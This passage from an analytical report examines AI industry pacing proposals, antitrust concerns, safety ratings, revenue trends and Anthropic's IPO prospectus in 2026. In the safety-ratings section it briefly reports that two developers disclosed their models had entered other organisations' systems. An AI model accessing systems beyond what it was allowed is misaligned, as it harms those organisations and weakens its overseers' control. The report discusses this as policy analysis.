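In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on September 12, 2026, Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that governments cooperate internationally. Anthropic promised to admit the evaluators whatever its rivals did. Altman agreed within hours and promised the same for OpenAI. Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, and Musk supported the general direction.

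More than 1,300 computer scientists signed the letter "Pacing the Frontier", according to *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. They want the US government to support international work on tools that would make it possible to pace AI development. They did not ask for an immediate halt, perhaps because nobody yet has a reliable way to check that every developer has slowed down.

The AI developers Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29. They agreed to four layers of controls and audits, including internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The Accord is voluntary, sets no penalties and doesn't limit how fast anyone develops AI, so in Gan's model it does not slow the race.

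Amodei asked for more in a second essay on November 30. He wants Congress to require risk assessments, independent audits and embedded evaluators, and to make a developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next one. His plan would also let the government block training or a release. The same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass people. Each company would have to prove its safeguards before crossing the next limit. Hassabis endorsed a call by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact to keep AI under human control.

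As Ya Libnan points out, the first essay had by then produced no new laws, although two states had passed audit laws earlier in the year. The companies' behaviour fits the theory that each would prefer a slower race but won't slow down much alone. Thezvi reads Anthropic's stock-market filing the same way. He thinks the company will accept embedded evaluators on its own but considers the rest of pacing useless unless the whole industry joins. The November delay goes somewhat further than that.

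Competition law makes a private agreement to slow down risky. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that subscribers sued the four developers a week after the first essay. The subscribers claim the companies illegally coordinated a slowdown that made the subscriptions less valuable. They do not object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation.

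*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the companies' request for an exemption from antitrust law "a ruse" and proposes a way to structure safety talks in the meantime. That suspicion is reasonable if companies want to discuss prices or products as well as safety. But companies that could be sued for agreeing to slow down have another reason to keep racing. A law that set the pace of development would avoid both problems, because the companies would not have to agree on anything among themselves.

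### Whether a common rule would protect the leaders

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies would use regulation to keep out competitors. He argues that a large developer with a single family of models can afford the fixed costs of compliance, but the many businesses that build small custom models cannot.

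Suppose compliance costs $5 million a year. Anthropic had revenue of nearly $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and at that rate it would pay less than 0.01 percent of its annual revenue. A start-up with annual revenue of $20 million would pay 25 percent. If the rule applied only to companies with revenue above $500 million, as the Illinois audit law does, the start-up would pay nothing and the smallest companies covered would pay about 1 percent.

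A revenue threshold addresses most of Sacks's objection, but it leaves small developers unregulated. Supporters of AI safety also worry about some of those developers' models, particularly ones that people can download and change. The dispute is therefore partly about whether only large companies will build dangerous systems.

The 60- to 90-day wait would mainly burden the leading companies, which use their own models most heavily in research. According to thezvi, Anthropic's core business plan is to use AI to improve AI, and the company says it would lose to rivals if it failed. Anthropic is asking Congress to slow the activity it considers most important to its success, which a company that only wanted to burden start-ups would have little reason to do.

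A limit on speed could still help incumbents by making it harder for others to catch up. A company that was losing ground might also want a slowdown to stop the leader from pulling away. That motive was plausible for Anthropic in September, after a quarter in which thezvi thinks it had struggled against OpenAI, but less plausible in November, when by his account it had the best model again. Amodei made the same request both times, which is modest evidence that he means it.

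### Independent safety ratings

AI companies would have more to gain from being careful if buyers could easily compare their safety. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, publishes one of the best-known comparisons. For its AI Safety Index of December 2025, eight outside experts graded eight companies on 35 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, current harms and governance. They used public documents and the companies' answers to a questionnaire. Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and the other five a D or D−.

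SaferAI, another non-profit, scores how well companies manage risk. In July 2025 it gave Anthropic 35 percent, OpenAI 33, Meta 22, Google DeepMind 20 and xAI 18. The two organisations agree on the top two companies but not on whether Google DeepMind is ahead of Meta, so the middle rankings depend on the method.

Two of the most commercially successful developers come first in both ratings. This is hard to reconcile with a simple version of the pressure theory, in which careful companies fall behind. It is more consistent with the airline evidence, in which carriers with healthy profits had fewer accidents. But successful companies can also afford more staff to write policies and answer questionnaires, and companies get credit in both ratings for what they publish.

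Neither rating measures how likely a company is to cause a catastrophe. Both came out before the incidents and pauses of 2026, and before Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause. A buyer who relied on them would have chosen one of the two companies that later disclosed their models had entered other organisations' systems. This doesn't prove the ratings wrong, because these companies also had some of the most capable models and may have been more open about their failures.

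### How revenue changed after the incidents

OpenAI's revenue seems to have grown quickly after July 2026, whereas it should have suffered if customers punished unsafe developers. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) cites a Reuters source who said in October that OpenAI's annualised revenue had reached $50 billion, and that the company had told investors growth accelerated after it launched Astra. Axios had reported a figure near $70 billion in late September, but according to Reuters that was the forecast for the end of the year. Although both reports relied on unnamed sources, both figures are higher than the roughly $40 billion reported in mid-August.

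Anthropic's revenue grew too, but more slowly, rising 47 percent to $16.96 billion in the third quarter after more than doubling in the second. It also went from an operating profit of $974 million to a loss of $567 million. Anthropic disclosed its own incidents at the end of July, so the timing would fit customers penalizing it for them. Thezvi offers other reasons: disappointing models, customers' concerns about how long Anthropic kept their data, strong competition from Astra, and perhaps the season.

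Both companies had disclosed incidents within a few weeks, so customers could not punish one by moving to the other. Revenue might also have grown faster without the incidents, and total sales don't show how many cautious buyers left. Still, nothing from that quarter suggests that a developer lost as much from safety failures as it gained from a better model. OpenAI's experience in particular fits the suspicion that buyers will tolerate some faults in exchange for performance.

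The companies also compete on price. OpenAI cut the prices of its cheaper models, said usage rose as a result, and told investors further cuts were possible. Lower margins would leave less money for precautions, although a company that can raise tens of billions of dollars from investors depends less on its margins than a small airline does.

### What investors paid

On November 19, 2026, Anthropic became the first frontier developer to list on a stock exchange. In early October, prospective buyers thought the company might be worth up to $2 trillion, but by November they were discussing $1.2 to $1.3 trillion. The Paypers links the first drop in its value to a company briefing on its finances and a later one to a 6.4 percent fall in the Nasdaq 100 index on November 5, neither of which had an obvious connection with safety.

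Anthropic priced its initial public offering at $83 a share, above its planned range of $70 to $78, and sold more shares than it had intended. According to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026), the company raised more than $107 billion, including private sales, and the shares closed 17 percent higher on the first day. Anthropic had not yet announced its training delay, so these prices don't show how shareholders judged the delay.

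After its incidents and pauses, OpenAI was reportedly seeking new funding at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, up from $852 billion in March.

Investors have little reason to mark down a company's shares for the risk that AI kills everyone. Even if they put that risk at 5 percent, they couldn't protect themselves by selling Anthropic's shares and buying something else, because its rivals' shares, government bonds and cash would all become worthless in the same event. Thezvi makes the same observation about Anthropic's shares and bonds. Investors have more reason to worry about an accident that bankrupts one developer and leaves the rest of the economy intact.

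### Safety in Anthropic's prospectus

A company that sells shares to the American public must warn buyers about what could hurt its business. Anthropic's 335-page filing includes warnings of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (CBS News, *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*) alongside the usual warnings of a company going public (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

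Some of the warnings support the idea of market discipline. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that Anthropic says a failure to manage AI safety could damage its brand, finances and operating results. Executives who believe this have a selfish reason to be careful. A statement in a prospectus deserves more weight than one in an essay, because investors can sue over a misleading prospectus.

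Other warnings describe the pressure to move fast. Anthropic tells investors that new models might develop too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them, and that the rest of the industry may not adopt similar safety measures. It also warns that if growth is slower than it expects, it could run short of cash and default on some of its financing, because most of its revenue depends on customers' usage while many of its infrastructure costs are fixed. The $69.8 billion due within a year is slightly more than Anthropic would earn in a year at its third-quarter rate. Anthropic has $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments, so one delayed model would not ruin it. But its total commitments of about $895 billion make sense only if revenue keeps growing quickly.

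Shareholders can't force Anthropic to move faster or more slowly. Its seven founders control 50.1 percent of the vote, and a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects four of the seven directors. Investors can still sell their shares, which would reduce the value of employees' stock and make it more expensive for the company to raise money. The founders' stake was worth about $150 billion at the offer price, so a 10 percent fall in the share price would cost them $15 billion.

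The content of the warnings is more informative than their length. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) compares the 69,800 words in Anthropic's risk section with 50,400 for Quantinuum, a quantum-computing company, and 15,600 for Meta. Companies commonly list every risk they can think of, partly because investors find it harder to sue over a danger they were told about.

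Thezvi thinks the filing plays down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to spend on safety, to make Anthropic sound like a normal company. If he is right, Anthropic's managers expected investors to see heavy safety spending as a drawback. That would be evidence against the idea that markets push AI companies to be safer, and it would come from the company with the strongest reputation for caution. However, it rests on one commentator's reading of a document written mostly by lawyers.

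In *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) objects that the filing contains little about the risks to everyone else, and argues that AI needs a second kind of prospectus to cover them. The risk plans that Illinois will require from 2028 would partly meet that need.
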